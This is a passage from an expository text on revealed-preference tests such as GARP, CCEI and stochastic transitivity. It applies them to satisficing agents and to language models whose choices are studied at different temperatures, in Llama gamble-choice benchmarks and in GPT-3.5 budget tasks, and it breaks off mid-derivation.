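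The choice of budgets also matters. Budgets drawn as Choi and colleagues drew theirs, extended to 20 goods and 25 rounds, give an area of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for grocery-like prices, because their rule keeps the budgets close enough together that they cross often. Other experimenters choose each new budget so that the agent can exactly afford its previous bundle. This guarantees a comparison every time, but it can make the test weaker. With 20 purchases of ten goods, Crawford and Tian find that it gives an area of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for prices drawn without that adjustment. A single extreme price can move the next budget so far in or out that it crosses few of the others. The method also creates an exact tie at every step, so the CCEI may overlook violations that do occur.

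Two goods therefore give a tester the most power for a given number of budgets, but the tester will never observe a cycle that lacks a conflicting pair. A tester who needs more goods should simulate random choosers on the planned budgets before collecting any choices, and change the budgets if most of the simulated choosers pass.

### What a test report must state

A report on a GARP test has to include the number of goods and the number of budgets, because together with the prices they determine how easy the test is to pass. It should include how the tester drew the prices and whether they were rounded, so that readers can judge whether ties were likely. It should also include the share of agents with no violations, an index of how large the violations were, and the version of that index.

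The report also has to give the pass rate of random choosers on the same budgets, by the same standard. If it counts a CCEI of 0.95 as a pass, it should give the share of random choosers who reach 0.95, not the share who satisfy GARP exactly. An average CCEI of 0.98 would be higher than that of any age group in Harbaugh's experiment, but random choosers would average the same on the shopper's two budgets.

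## What a satisficer's choices look like under these tests

A satisficer may pass even a test that random choosers nearly always fail. Whether her choices conflict with one another depends on how she searches and how she sets her standard.

Suppose an agent faces menus drawn from four options, w, x, y and z, whose utilities for her are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Her threshold is 2, so only y and z are acceptable. She looks at the options one at a time and takes the first acceptable one. If none is acceptable, she takes the best one she has seen.

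### A fixed threshold and a fixed search order

If her threshold and search order never change, the satisficer passes every menu test, because a single ranking fits all her choices. In that ranking, the acceptable options come first, in the order she searches them. The unacceptable options come below them, ranked by utility, with search order breaking ties.

If a menu contains an acceptable option, the satisficer takes the first one she comes to. If it contains none, she looks at everything and takes the option with the highest utility. In both cases she takes the highest-ranked option on the menu, so her choices match those of a maximizer with this ranking and satisfy alpha, WARP and SARP.

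If she searches alphabetically, the ranking is y, z, x, w. An analyst who recovers it from her choices will conclude that she prefers y to z, when she actually values z more but stops searching before she reaches it. If she searches in reverse alphabetical order, the ranking is z, y, x, w, although her utilities haven't changed. The recovered function reflects her search order among the options she would accept, and her utilities only among those she wouldn't. For Osborne and Rubinstein's employer, who hires the last candidate if nobody is good enough, the ranking of the unacceptable candidates also reflects the search order, but in reverse.

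A satisficer can also make the choices implied by any ranking, if her threshold is low enough that every option is acceptable and she searches in the order of the ranking. Satisficing with a fixed threshold and search order therefore allows exactly the same choice patterns as maximizing, so we cannot tell the two apart from choices, whichever menus we observe. With four options, both allow the same 24 of the 20,736 possible patterns.

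A tester who already knows what the options are worth can detect a failure to maximize that choices alone don't reveal. Suppose he adds a fifth option worth 10 and the satisficer considers it last. She still takes y whenever it is on the menu. If the options are sums of money, he can see that she is passing up a larger sum, but from her choices alone he would infer that she prefers y to the new option and find nothing inconsistent with maximizing.

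### When satisficing is the best way to search

A fixed threshold can itself result from maximizing. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, supposes that each look at a new option costs the agent k, and that she knows the distribution f from which the options' utilities come. If the best option she has seen is worth ū, one more look raises that value on average by

∫ (u − ū) f(u) du, taken over all u above ū.

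This gain shrinks as ū rises, so at some value u* it equals k. Below u* the gain from another look exceeds k, so she should take it even if it is her last. Above u* the gain is less than k and stays that way, because further looking can't make her best option worse. So her best plan is to stop at the first option worth more than u*, however many options remain.

If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain from another look is (1 − ū)²/2 when the best utility found so far is ū. A cost of 0.02 per look gives a threshold of 0.8, and a cost of 0.08 gives 0.6. Dean cautions that the result depends on special assumptions, including that the agent learns nothing about the distribution as she searches.

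This agent maximizes utility minus search costs, but a menu test recovers a different function. If she searches alphabetically, the test ranks y above z, even though z gives her higher utility. She chooses y only because the expected gain from examining another option is less than the search cost.

### When the search order varies

Now suppose the agent with threshold 2 searches each menu in a fresh random order. Four of the eleven menus contain both acceptable options: {y, z}, {w, y, z}, {x, y, z} and {w, x, y, z}. She takes y or z from each of them with equal probability. Her choices from the other seven menus don't depend on the order, because each contains at most one acceptable option.

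She passes only if she takes y from all four menus or z from all four, because any mixture of the two violates WARP. Each of these two patterns has probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so she passes with probability 1/8.

The lower her threshold, the more often a random search order makes her choices conflict.

| Threshold | Acceptable options | Menus with at least two acceptable options | Probability of passing |
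|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | z | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y, z | 4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | x, y, z | 8 | 1/96 |
| 0 | w, x, y, z | 11 | 1/864 |

With a threshold of 3 she behaves exactly like a maximizer. With a threshold of 0 she takes whatever she sees first, so she is the uniform random chooser, and her choices fit a ranking with probability 1/864, or about 0.12%. With a threshold of 2 she usually fails, but dropping at most two of her eleven choices makes the rest consistent, so her Houtman–Maks index is at least 9/11, or about 0.82.

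All of her violations involve y and z, because she searches as if the two were equally good. If a tester offered her each menu many times and recorded every option she ever took, the record would satisfy alpha and beta, and a utility function with values 0, 1, 2 and 2 for w, x, y and z would fit it. Aguiar, Boccardi Chalela and Dean (2016), in *Satisficing and stochastic choice*, prove a general result of this kind for an agent with fixed preferences and a random search order. Such an agent's choices can vary only among options that have some chance of being chosen from every menu that contains them, and the rest of her choices must fit ordinary utility maximization.

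A tester who controls the search order can learn more. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) characterizes agents who take either the first or the last of the best options on a list. The satisficer is such an agent if we count y and z as tied for best. *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2011) studies people whose rankings vary with circumstances that don't affect their payoffs, and treats satisficing as one possible cause. When we compare our agent's rankings under several fixed orders, y and z change places while x always stays above w. This identifies the acceptable options, but no search order will reveal that z is worth more to her than y.

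An analyst who sees one choice from each menu and doesn't know the search order can make satisficing fit any record. As Dean points out, the analyst only has to assume that every option is above the threshold and that the agent came to the chosen one first. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) holds that satisficing has testable implications for such data only if the search order never changes. But with a fixed order it has the same implications as maximizing, so a record of single choices can refute satisficing only if it also refutes maximizing.

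### When the threshold depends on the menu

People may lower their standards when a menu becomes hard to survey. Tyson allows for this with a threshold θ(A) that depends on the menu A. An option is acceptable if its utility is at least θ(A), and the agent may name more than one. In his example, the four options again have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Menu | Threshold | Acceptable options |
|---|---|---|
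| w, x, y, z | 1 | x, y, z |
| w, x, y | 1 | x, y |
| w, x, z | 3 | z |
| w, y, z | 2 | y, z |
| x, y, z | 3 | z |
| w, x | 1 | x |
| w, y | 2 | y |
| w, z | 3 | z |
| x, y | 1 | x, y |
| x, z | 3 | z |
| y, z | 3 | z |

The agent accepts only z from {x, y, z}. When the tester adds w, the worst option, the agent also accepts x and y, which violates alpha.

Tyson's explanation is that she doesn't notice all her own preferences. When she has three options, she sees that z is better than x, but when she has four, she sees only that w is worse than the others. He requires that any preference she notices in a large menu also be one she notices in every smaller menu containing both options. But she can notice a preference in a small menu and miss it in a larger one, which is how alpha fails.

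The requirement assumes that extra options never make a comparison easier. Tyson considers a possible counterexample in which someone must choose between a firing squad and electrocution, and adding dinner with the Queen makes the choice much easier. This breaks the requirement only if the person notices a preference between the two executions when dinner is available and not when it isn't. The requirement does fail when a menu carries information, as the one with frog's legs did for the diner.

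Tyson proves that, for a finite set of options, two conditions characterize his version of satisficing:

- The agent's choices from pairs contain no cycle.
- If a menu grows and she still accepts any option from the old menu, she still accepts every option that she accepted before.

His conditions also require that when a menu grows, the new threshold is either above the value of everything on the old menu or no higher than the old threshold. Adding z to {w, x} raises the threshold from 1 to 3, which is more than w or x is worth, so she is certain to be better off. Adding w to {x, y, z} lowers it from 3 to 1, and she may end up with x when she would otherwise have had z.

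A tester who records only one choice from each menu is likely to find violations. If Tyson's agent picks at random among her acceptable options, she passes with probability 1/12. She always chooses z over x and over y in pairs, so to pass she must also choose z from {w, x, y, z} and {w, y, z}, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2. She must also make the same choice between x and y from {x, y} as from {w, x, y}, which has probability 1/2.

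A satisficer's violations needn't be random. Tyson (2008), in *Satisficing and Salience*, assumes that the agent takes the most eye-catching of her acceptable options. In a similar example with four options, x is the most eye-catching. She takes x from the full menu but z from {x, y, z}, violating WARP in the same way every time. For an ordinary maximizer, prominence could only break exact ties, so it could never lead her to choose a worse option.

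### Differences too small to notice

In 1956 Duncan Luce proposed a model in which the agent accepts any option whose utility is within a fixed distance of the best on the menu. *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior* (van Rooij, 2011) repeats Luce's example of sugar in coffee. Someone may be indifferent between 100 and 101 grains, between 101 and 102, and so on up to 5,000, but probably not between 100 and 5,000.

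Luce's agent satisfies alpha, because an option close to the best on a large menu is at least as close to the best on any smaller menu that contains it. But she can violate beta. If x, y and z are worth 1, 2 and 3 and she ignores differences of 1 or less, she accepts both x and y from {x, y}. Once z is on the menu, she still accepts y but rejects x.

Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, lets the distance grow as options are added to the menu. As evidence she cites research on choice overload, including a 1982 study by Naresh Malhotra in which people chose among hypothetical houses. They picked the one closest to their stated ideal 34% of the time when there were 15 options and 23% when there were 25.

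Frick's model allows patterns that Tyson's theory rules out. Suppose a shopper ignores price differences under 10 cents on menus of at least a certain size. Offered two candy bars at $0.99 and $0.95 that are equally attractive apart from price, she accepts either one. When the shop adds a third at $0.87, she rejects the $0.99 bar but still accepts the $0.95 one. Tyson's theory would require her to keep accepting both or reject both.

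In Frick's model, a tester can infer that one option is better than another in two ways. If the agent accepts x and rejects y from the same menu, x is better than y. If adding x to a menu makes her reject something she accepted before, x is better than everything on the old menu, because the model assumes that her tolerance never shrinks as the menu grows. Frick proves that the model fits an agent's choices if and only if these inferences never form a cycle. For example, it rules out an agent who accepts both options from every pair of x, y and z but only z from all three. Adding y to {x, z} makes her reject x, so y must be better than z, but she accepts z and rejects y from the full menu, so z must also be better than y.

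A tester can compare these models by counting the records each one allows. Suppose the tester asks an agent to name every acceptable option from each of the four menus that three options can form, which are the three pairs and the full menu. Each pair has three possible answers and the full menu has seven, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible records.

| Rule for accepting an option | Records allowed | Share |
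|---|---|---|
| Only the best (a ranking with ties) | 13 | 7% |
| Within a fixed distance of the best (Luce) | 19 | 10% |
| Tyson's conditions | 43 | 23% |
| Within a distance that never shrinks as the menu grows (Frick) | 55 | 29% |
| At least a threshold that can be anything on each menu | 97 | 51% |

Frick shows that adding alpha to her model gives Luce's, adding Tyson's condition on growing menus gives Tyson's, and adding both gives ordinary maximization. The three weaker models still rule out many patterns of choice, so a tester can refute them. But they differ from maximization only when the agent sometimes accepts several options from a menu, because under any of them an agent who accepts exactly one option from every menu must be accepting the best one.

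Van Rooij finds a standard that ignores the menu rather uninteresting. He holds that what counts as good depends on the alternatives, and that "better" should be defined in terms of "good" rather than "best". He lets the agent sort the options on a menu into clearly good, clearly bad and neither, and derives Luce's kind of preference from conditions on how she sorts. This helps explain where preferences with unnoticeable differences might come from. The fixed standard matters more for testing whether an agent maximizes, though, because combined with a fixed search order it produces no violations.

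A threshold that depends on the menu can also explain the camera buyers, who moved toward camera B when an inferior camera C was added. Adding C could raise the threshold to a level that B reaches and A doesn't. *Adaptive stochastic search* (Aguiar and Kimya, 2019) combines such a threshold with a random search order and shows that the model accommodates this kind of shift in choices.

### Reaching a target on a budget

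On budgets, an agent who buys the cheapest bundle that reaches a fixed target always satisfies GARP. Every bundle she has bought reaches the target, so on any occasion t she could have met it with the bundle xₛ from any other occasion. She bought xₜ because nothing that met the target was cheaper. Therefore

pₜ·xₜ ≤ pₜ·xₛ for every two purchases s and t.

A GARP violation requires that another of the agent's purchases would have cost strictly less than what she spent, which never happens here. Her CCEI is 1 and her money pump index is 0 at any prices and for any number of budgets. The Afriat inequalities hold with uₜ = 0 and λₜ = 1 for every purchase. The proof assumes only that the target stays the same, so it also covers goods that come only in whole units.

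Suppose a satisficer buys two goods in quantities x and y, and her target is x times y = 16. The cheapest way to reach it is to spend the same amount on each good, so she buys (4, 4) at prices (1, 1), (2, 8) at prices (4, 1), and (8, 2) at prices (1, 4).

| Prices | Cost of (4, 4) | Cost of (2, 8) | Cost of (8, 2) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | 10 | 10 | (4, 4) |
| (4, 1) | 20 | 16 | 34 | (2, 8) |
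| (1, 4) | 20 | 34 | 16 | (8, 2) |

On each occasion, the other two bundles would have cost more than she spent, so no purchase is revealed preferred to another. A maximizer whose utility is x times y would buy the same three bundles with incomes of 8, 16 and 16, so we can't distinguish the two agents using only a record of prices and purchases.

Her target can be high or low, and can even change from round to round, without causing a GARP violation, as long as she always measures it by the product of the quantities. The cheapest bundle with a given product also has the highest product that the same money could buy.

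A satisficer who always buys the cheapest bundle that reaches her target makes consistent choices. One who buys the first such bundle she finds can fail the tests. Suppose she buys (2, 8) for 10 at prices (1, 1), and (4, 4) for 20 at prices (4, 1). Both bundles reach the target, but each time the other one would have been cheaper, at 8 and 16. Her choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.8. An agent can also fail to maximize because she misses small differences between bundles. *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2021) shows that an analyst can still recover such an agent's true preferences from her choices.

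The agent with a target differs from a maximizer in what she does with money she doesn't need. Suppose each has $20 in every round and can't keep the change. The maximizer spends it all, on (10, 10), (2.5, 10) and (10, 2.5). The agent with a target spends $8, $16 and $16 and leaves the rest unspent.

A design that forces subjects to spend everything hides this difference. If the agent with a target spends all her money by scaling up her cheapest bundle, she buys what the maximizer buys. If subjects can keep the change, a maximizer who values cash may also leave some unspent. To detect this kind of satisficing, a tester should let subjects leave money unspent, make that money worthless to them, and record how much they leave.

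### Recording the search

On menus, a tester can separate satisficing from maximizing by recording what happens before the final choice. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) worked out which records of provisional choices fit a search that stops at a threshold, and Caplin and colleagues collected such records from 76 students. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, written as arithmetic in words. Students could change their selection at any time, and the computer paid whichever option was selected at a random moment within two minutes, which gave them a reason to keep their best find selected. A satisficer who evaluates options one at a time should switch only to larger sums and stop once a sum reaches her threshold, whereas a maximizer should keep looking until she has seen everything. For 68 of the 76 students, the switches went upward more consistently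 than those of 95% of simulated random choosers. Depending on the list, the estimated thresholds correctly described 78% to 90% of decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50% for random decisions. For the simpler sums, the threshold rose from $9.54 with 10 options to $15.54 with 40, although in Dean's calculation the best threshold doesn't depend on the number of options.

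## Testing an agent that answers differently each time it is asked

Alpha, WARP, SARP and GARP all assume that an agent gives one answer to each choice set. A satisficer who searches in a new order each time breaks that assumption. So does a language model, because it samples its answers at random. Suppose each of a model's answers about a pair independently agrees with the ranking a, b, c 90% of the time. If a tester asks about each of the three pairs once, the answers form a cycle 9% of the time, even though the model favors the same ranking throughout.

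The tester can set the model's temperature to zero to make its answers repeatable, ask each question many times and keep the majority answer, or test the probabilities of the answers directly.

### Temperature zero and majority answers

A language model gives every possible next fragment of text, or token, a score called a logit. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability is

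P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens. The temperature τ is a setting that the user can often choose. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and as τ falls toward zero the highest-scoring token takes all of the probability. At temperature zero the model therefore gives one answer to each prompt, and the tests for single choices apply unchanged.

Testing a model at temperature zero discards the strength of its leaning, since an answer it would give 51% of the time looks the same as one it would give 99% of the time. It can also misrepresent a model that people run at a higher temperature. Suppose a model asked to name a drink starts with "iced" 60% of the time and otherwise says "water". After "iced" it says "tea" slightly more often than "coffee". At temperature zero it always answers "iced tea", but at the higher temperature it gives that answer only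 about 31% of the time, and its most common answer is "water", at 40%.

Taking the majority of many answers avoids this problem. On pairs, this amounts to testing *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if the agent picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, it picks a over c at least half the time. This condition holds if and only if some utility function gives a at least as much utility as b exactly when the agent picks a over b at least half the time. When the answer is a single token, such as "1" or "2", the majority answer and the temperature-zero answer are the same, because temperature doesn't change which token is more probable.

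### Drawing a ranking for each choice

In a random utility model, the agent draws a utility function from a fixed distribution each time it chooses, then picks the option that maximizes it. A guest might rank tea first on most days and coffee first on the others, so her answers vary even though she maximizes every time. The model can be tested because the distribution has to be the same for every menu.

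Every random utility model satisfies *regularity*, which says that adding an option to a menu can't raise the probability of any option already there. Regularity is the counterpart of alpha for probabilities, and it holds because each ranking she might draw leads to choices that satisfy alpha. The camera buyers on Osborne and Rubinstein's website violated regularity as a group, because adding camera C raised camera B's share from 52% to 68%. With about 1,300 answers to each question, chance would rarely move that difference by more than four points. No fixed mixture of rankings among the visitors can explain the shift.

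With three options, regularity is also sufficient for a random utility model. With four or more, a tester has to check further inequalities, which Jean-Claude Falmagne proved sufficient in 1978.

If the tester offers only pairs, regularity can't be checked directly, because no pair contains another. Random utility still restricts the answers. Consider the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". Any strict ranking of the three options makes one or two of them true, never none and never all three. A mixture of rankings therefore has to satisfy the triangle condition:

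1 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

If the agent picks a over b, b over c and c over a with probability 0.7 each, the probabilities sum to 2.1. This exceeds the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings can produce its choices. If each probability is 0.6, the sum is 1.8 and the agent passes, although its majority answers form the same cycle.

An agent produces the second case if it draws each of the rankings abc, bca and cab with probability 4/15, and each of the reverse rankings, cba, acb and bac, with probability 1/15. It then picks a over b when it draws abc, cab or acb, which has probability 9/15, or 0.6. It picks b over c and c over a with the same probability. A committee of fifteen with rankings in these proportions would prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by nine votes to six. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785.

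Passing the majority test doesn't guarantee passing the triangle condition either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that always picks a over b and b over c, but picks a over c only half the time. Its majorities don't conflict, but the sum is 2.5. If its choices came from a mixture of rankings, every ranking would have to place a above b and b above c, so the agent would pick a over c every time.

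For up to five options, an agent's pairwise choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings exactly when every set of three options satisfies the triangle condition. With six or more, they must also satisfy further inequalities. Both the mixture test and weak stochastic transitivity are fairly strict with five options. About 5% of all possible sets of pairwise probabilities fit a mixture, and about 12% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

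### Stronger conditions

R. Duncan Luce's *independence of irrelevant alternatives* is a stricter condition. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of any two options to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Softmax has this property if each option's score is the same on every menu, because the sum in the denominator cancels when we divide one probability by another.

A random utility model can violate Luce's condition. Suppose a guest wants tea on half of all days and coffee on the other half, and chooses at random between two identical cups of coffee. If she is offered tea and one cup of coffee, she takes each half the time. If she is offered tea and both cups, she takes tea half the time and each coffee a quarter of the time. The ratio of her probability of taking tea to her probability of taking the first cup of coffee rises from 1 to 2, although her tastes haven't changed.

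*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out stronger versions of stochastic transitivity. They apply when the agent picks a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to pick a over c more often than the less frequent of these two choices, unless all three probabilities are equal. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick a over c at least as often as the more frequent one. For example, if an agent picks a over b 90% of the time and b over c 80% of the time, the moderate version requires it to pick a over c more than 80% of the time, and the strong version requires at least 90%.

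| Condition | How often it must pick a over c |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| A mixture of rankings | at least 70% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | more than 80% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 90% |
| Luce's condition | about 97% |

The last figure is exact because odds multiply under Luce's condition, so odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 give 36 to 1.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven language models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They use "random utility" more narrowly, for an agent that compares fixed scores plus independent noise, which implies strong stochastic transitivity. They rejected this narrower model for nearly every combination of language model and task. A mixture of several noisy rankings usually predicted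 held-out comparisons at least as well as a single noisy ranking, and often better.

The researchers describe the result as a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that the rankings may come from the many people whose writing and feedback went into training. The results on factual questions cast doubt on this as a general explanation. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This looks like confusion about Denver, as the researchers say. They also concede that noise correlated across comparisons could produce the same pattern as a mixture of rankings. Even when a mixture fits, pairwise choices may not identify it. An agent that draws the ranking abc or cba with equal probability picks each option from each pair half the time, and so does one that draws bac or cab.

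### What averaging over prompts can hide

Testers often average over several wordings, or over both orders of the options, to get one probability for each pair. Averaging can create consistency that no single prompt has. Suppose a model always picks a over b, b over c and c over a under one wording, and always picks the reverse under another. Its choices under each wording fail every test above, but the averaged probabilities are all one half and pass them all.

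Wasson and colleagues found this effect in five models that were asked to choose the worse of two moral violations. Each model faced 12 sets of 21 pairs, covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. Gemini 2.5 Flash satisfied the random utility conditions in none of its 12 sets, but it satisfied them when the researchers averaged the sets. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also passed on their averages, though none had passed in more than five sets.

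If a tester averages results over both orders of each pair, a model that always takes the first option chooses each option half the time, so it passes the test while ignoring what the options are. Averaging helps the tester estimate what the model prefers, because it removes a bias toward one position. To check whether the model's choices are consistent, the tester should also report the results for each order separately.

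### Softmax as a random utility model

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that when a model answers with a single token, softmax is exactly a random utility model. The logit uᵢ is the systematic part of the utility of token i, and the model behaves as if it chose the token with the highest value of uᵢ + τεᵢ. The εᵢ are independent random shocks from the Gumbel distribution, so each is below t with probability exp(−e⁻ᵗ).

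To see why, fix a value t for the shock to token i. Every other token j falls short if its shock is below t + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. We multiply the probabilities of these events, multiply by the density of t, and add up over all values of t. Writing s for e⁻ᵗ, this gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(−sK) ds = 1/K, taken over s from 0 to ∞, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ),

and 1/K is the softmax formula.

The proposition holds whatever the logits are, so it applies even to a model whose weights are random numbers. Any positive probabilities that add to 1 can be written as a softmax with uᵢ = τ ln P(i). Since the model computes new logits for every prompt, its "utility function" may change with the menu, like the function u(x, A) that can explain any choices. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that the order within one prompt is "transitive by construction" and that only comparisons between separate menus provide a test.

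The claim becomes testable when the tester requires each option to keep the same utility across prompts. The utility must belong to the option rather than to the token "A", which stands for whatever the prompt lists under that letter. The differences in utility around any cycle must then add to zero. At temperature 1, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a logit difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the 0.7 cycle gives a total of 2.54 instead of 0. The 0.6 cycle gives 1.22, so it also fails, although a mixture of rankings can explain it. Softmax with fixed utilities is therefore a much stronger claim than random utility in general. It implies Luce's condition, which none of the twelve models Buchanan and Foster measured fully satisfied.

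Temperature also affects the result, because dividing every logit by τ moves each probability toward one half as τ rises. At temperature 2, the 0.7 cycle becomes a cycle of about 0.6 and passes the triangle condition, although the model's scores haven't changed. In this example, any temperature above about 1.22 is enough to pass. A tester should therefore state the temperature and shouldn't treat a pass at a high temperature as a sign of clearer preferences.

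### How many answers a tester needs

For one-token answers, a tester can sometimes read the probabilities directly from the model. If the developer doesn't release them, or if the model writes out its reasoning first, the tester has to estimate them by sampling. If the agent chooses an option with probability p, the share of n independent answers that choose it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near one half, 20 answers give a standard error of about 0.11, and an exactly indifferent agent will split them 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 625 answers.

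Errors this large can reverse the result of testing a cycle. With 20 answers to each pair, an agent with cyclic probabilities of 0.6, which satisfies the triangle condition, will appear to violate it about 12% of the time. An agent with probabilities of 0.7, which violates the condition, will appear to satisfy it about a third of the time. With 200 answers to each pair, the second error rate falls to about 4%.

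Collecting more answers doesn't help the majority test if the agent is indifferent. Suppose there are five options, and the agent picks each option in a pair with probability one half. A utility function with ties describes this agent. But if the tester collects an odd number of answers to each pair, each majority is equally likely to go either way. Only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of majorities fit a strict ranking, so the agent fails 88% of the time. Reading the exact probabilities from a model removes the sampling error but not this problem, since a model that favors one option in each pair with probability 50.1% can still have a cycle in its preferences.

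### A test of ten Llama models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models using a statistical method that allows for sampling error. The models had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were "chat" or "instruct" models, which Meta trained further to follow instructions.

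The models chose between gambles from five sets of five gambles each, three from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments on people and two from later work. In one set, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky had designed such sets to induce cycles. Neighboring gambles have such similar chances of winning that a person may choose by the prize, but the difference in chances is hard to ignore when the gambles are far apart in the set.

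The researchers wrote each pair in six formats, such as percentages or fractions, and in both orders. They ran each prompt with ten random seeds, which made 60,000 trials, with 20 answers for each pair in each format. They limited every answer to one token and did not show any model its earlier choices.

For each model, gamble set and format, they compared two theories, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with an unrestricted model that allows any probabilities. They used a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one theory predicts the data than another. They counted a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive.

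Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 were evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture of rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. The mixture of rankings was the best theory for most models.

The small number of failures is weaker evidence of consistent preferences than it seems, because the analysis pooled the two orders in which the gambles were presented. A model that always took the first gamble would choose each gamble in 10 of its 20 answers on every pair. If all choice probabilities were equally likely beforehand, its Bayes factor would be about 19 in favor of the mixture, close to the maximum of 20, and exactly 1 for weak stochastic transitivity. Support for the mixture is therefore not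 enough to tell whether a model draws from several rankings or isn't weighing the gambles. The published list of seeds also repeats one number, and if that isn't a misprint, each pair has at most 18 independent answers.

The same researchers used these gambles again in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026). This time they read the token probabilities directly, tested 20 models, including the original ten, and found many more violations. At each temperature, a model could pass each test 30 times, once for each combination of gamble set and format.

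| Average passes out of 30 | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| Mixture of rankings | 28.5 | 24.9 |

Base models passed the mixture test more often and the majority test less often, as expected of models whose probabilities are near one half. The new scoring also counts even a slight cycle as a failure, whereas the Bayes factor treats it as inconclusive. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased average passes on the mixture test from 25.2 to 28.1, which the researchers attribute to probabilities moving toward one half.

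They also gave 12 of the models a record of their last ten choices before each new question. The average number of passes fell from 22.7 to 11.1 for weak stochastic transitivity and from 26.4 to 16.7 for the mixture test. Llama 2 13B Base passed the mixture test anywhere from 0 to 30 times, depending on the order of the questions. A tester who asks the same question 20 times in one conversation therefore can't assume that the answers are 20 draws from one distribution, and the standard error of 0.11 no longer applies.

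## Language models given budgets to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported the first budget test of a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, using a design that economists had already tried on people. In each round, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had 100 points to divide between two goods. Prices were drawn at random, much as Choi and colleagues drew theirs for Dutch adults. The researchers prompted the model to act as a human decision maker and choose the solutions it liked most.

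Chen and colleagues tested four versions of the task, each with different goods. In the risk version, the goods were two assets, only one of which would pay out. In the time version, they were money today and money in a month; in the social version, money for the decision maker and money for a stranger; and in the food version, meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times at temperature zero, with 25 rounds per run, and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

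| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 runs with no GARP violation | 95 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| GPT-3.5, average CCEI | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People, average CCEI | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Luck can't explain the second row, because 99.9% of the simulated agents that chose at random on these budgets violated GARP. The comparison with people is less informative than it looks, because 100 runs of one model at temperature zero are more like one person taking the test 100 times than 100 people taking it once.

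The last two rows come from changes that shouldn't matter to a maximizer. The original prompt gave prices as "1 point = X units", and the reworded one gave them as "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets were the same, but after the rewording 88% of runs in the social version had a CCEI below 0.9. In the other change, the model picked from 11 bundles on the budget line instead of naming its own division. People's scores also fell under both changes, but by less. Telling the model to act as a man, a woman, a child or an elderly person made no detectable difference. Neither did raising the temperature, although at temperature 1 almost 10% of the responses contained no usable answer.

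### A rule that passes without reading the prices

Chen and colleagues worried that a high CCEI might come from choices clustered in one part of the budget line, so they checked whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. The rank correlation between relative quantity and relative price averaged between −0.95 and −0.99 for the model, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

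An agent can pass both checks while ignoring the prices. Suppose it spends 50 of its 100 points on each good in every round. At prices (2, 1) it gets (25, 50), and at prices (1, 2) it gets (50, 25). Each bundle would have cost 125 at the other's prices, so neither is revealed preferred to the other.

The same holds for any fixed shares and any number of rounds. Let the agent spend a share a of its budget m on the first good and the rest on the second. At prices p and q it buys x = am/p and y = (1 − a)m/q. These quantities maximize the Cobb–Douglas utility function U(x, y) = xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas. To see this, take any other bundle (x′, y′) that the agent could have afforded. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so

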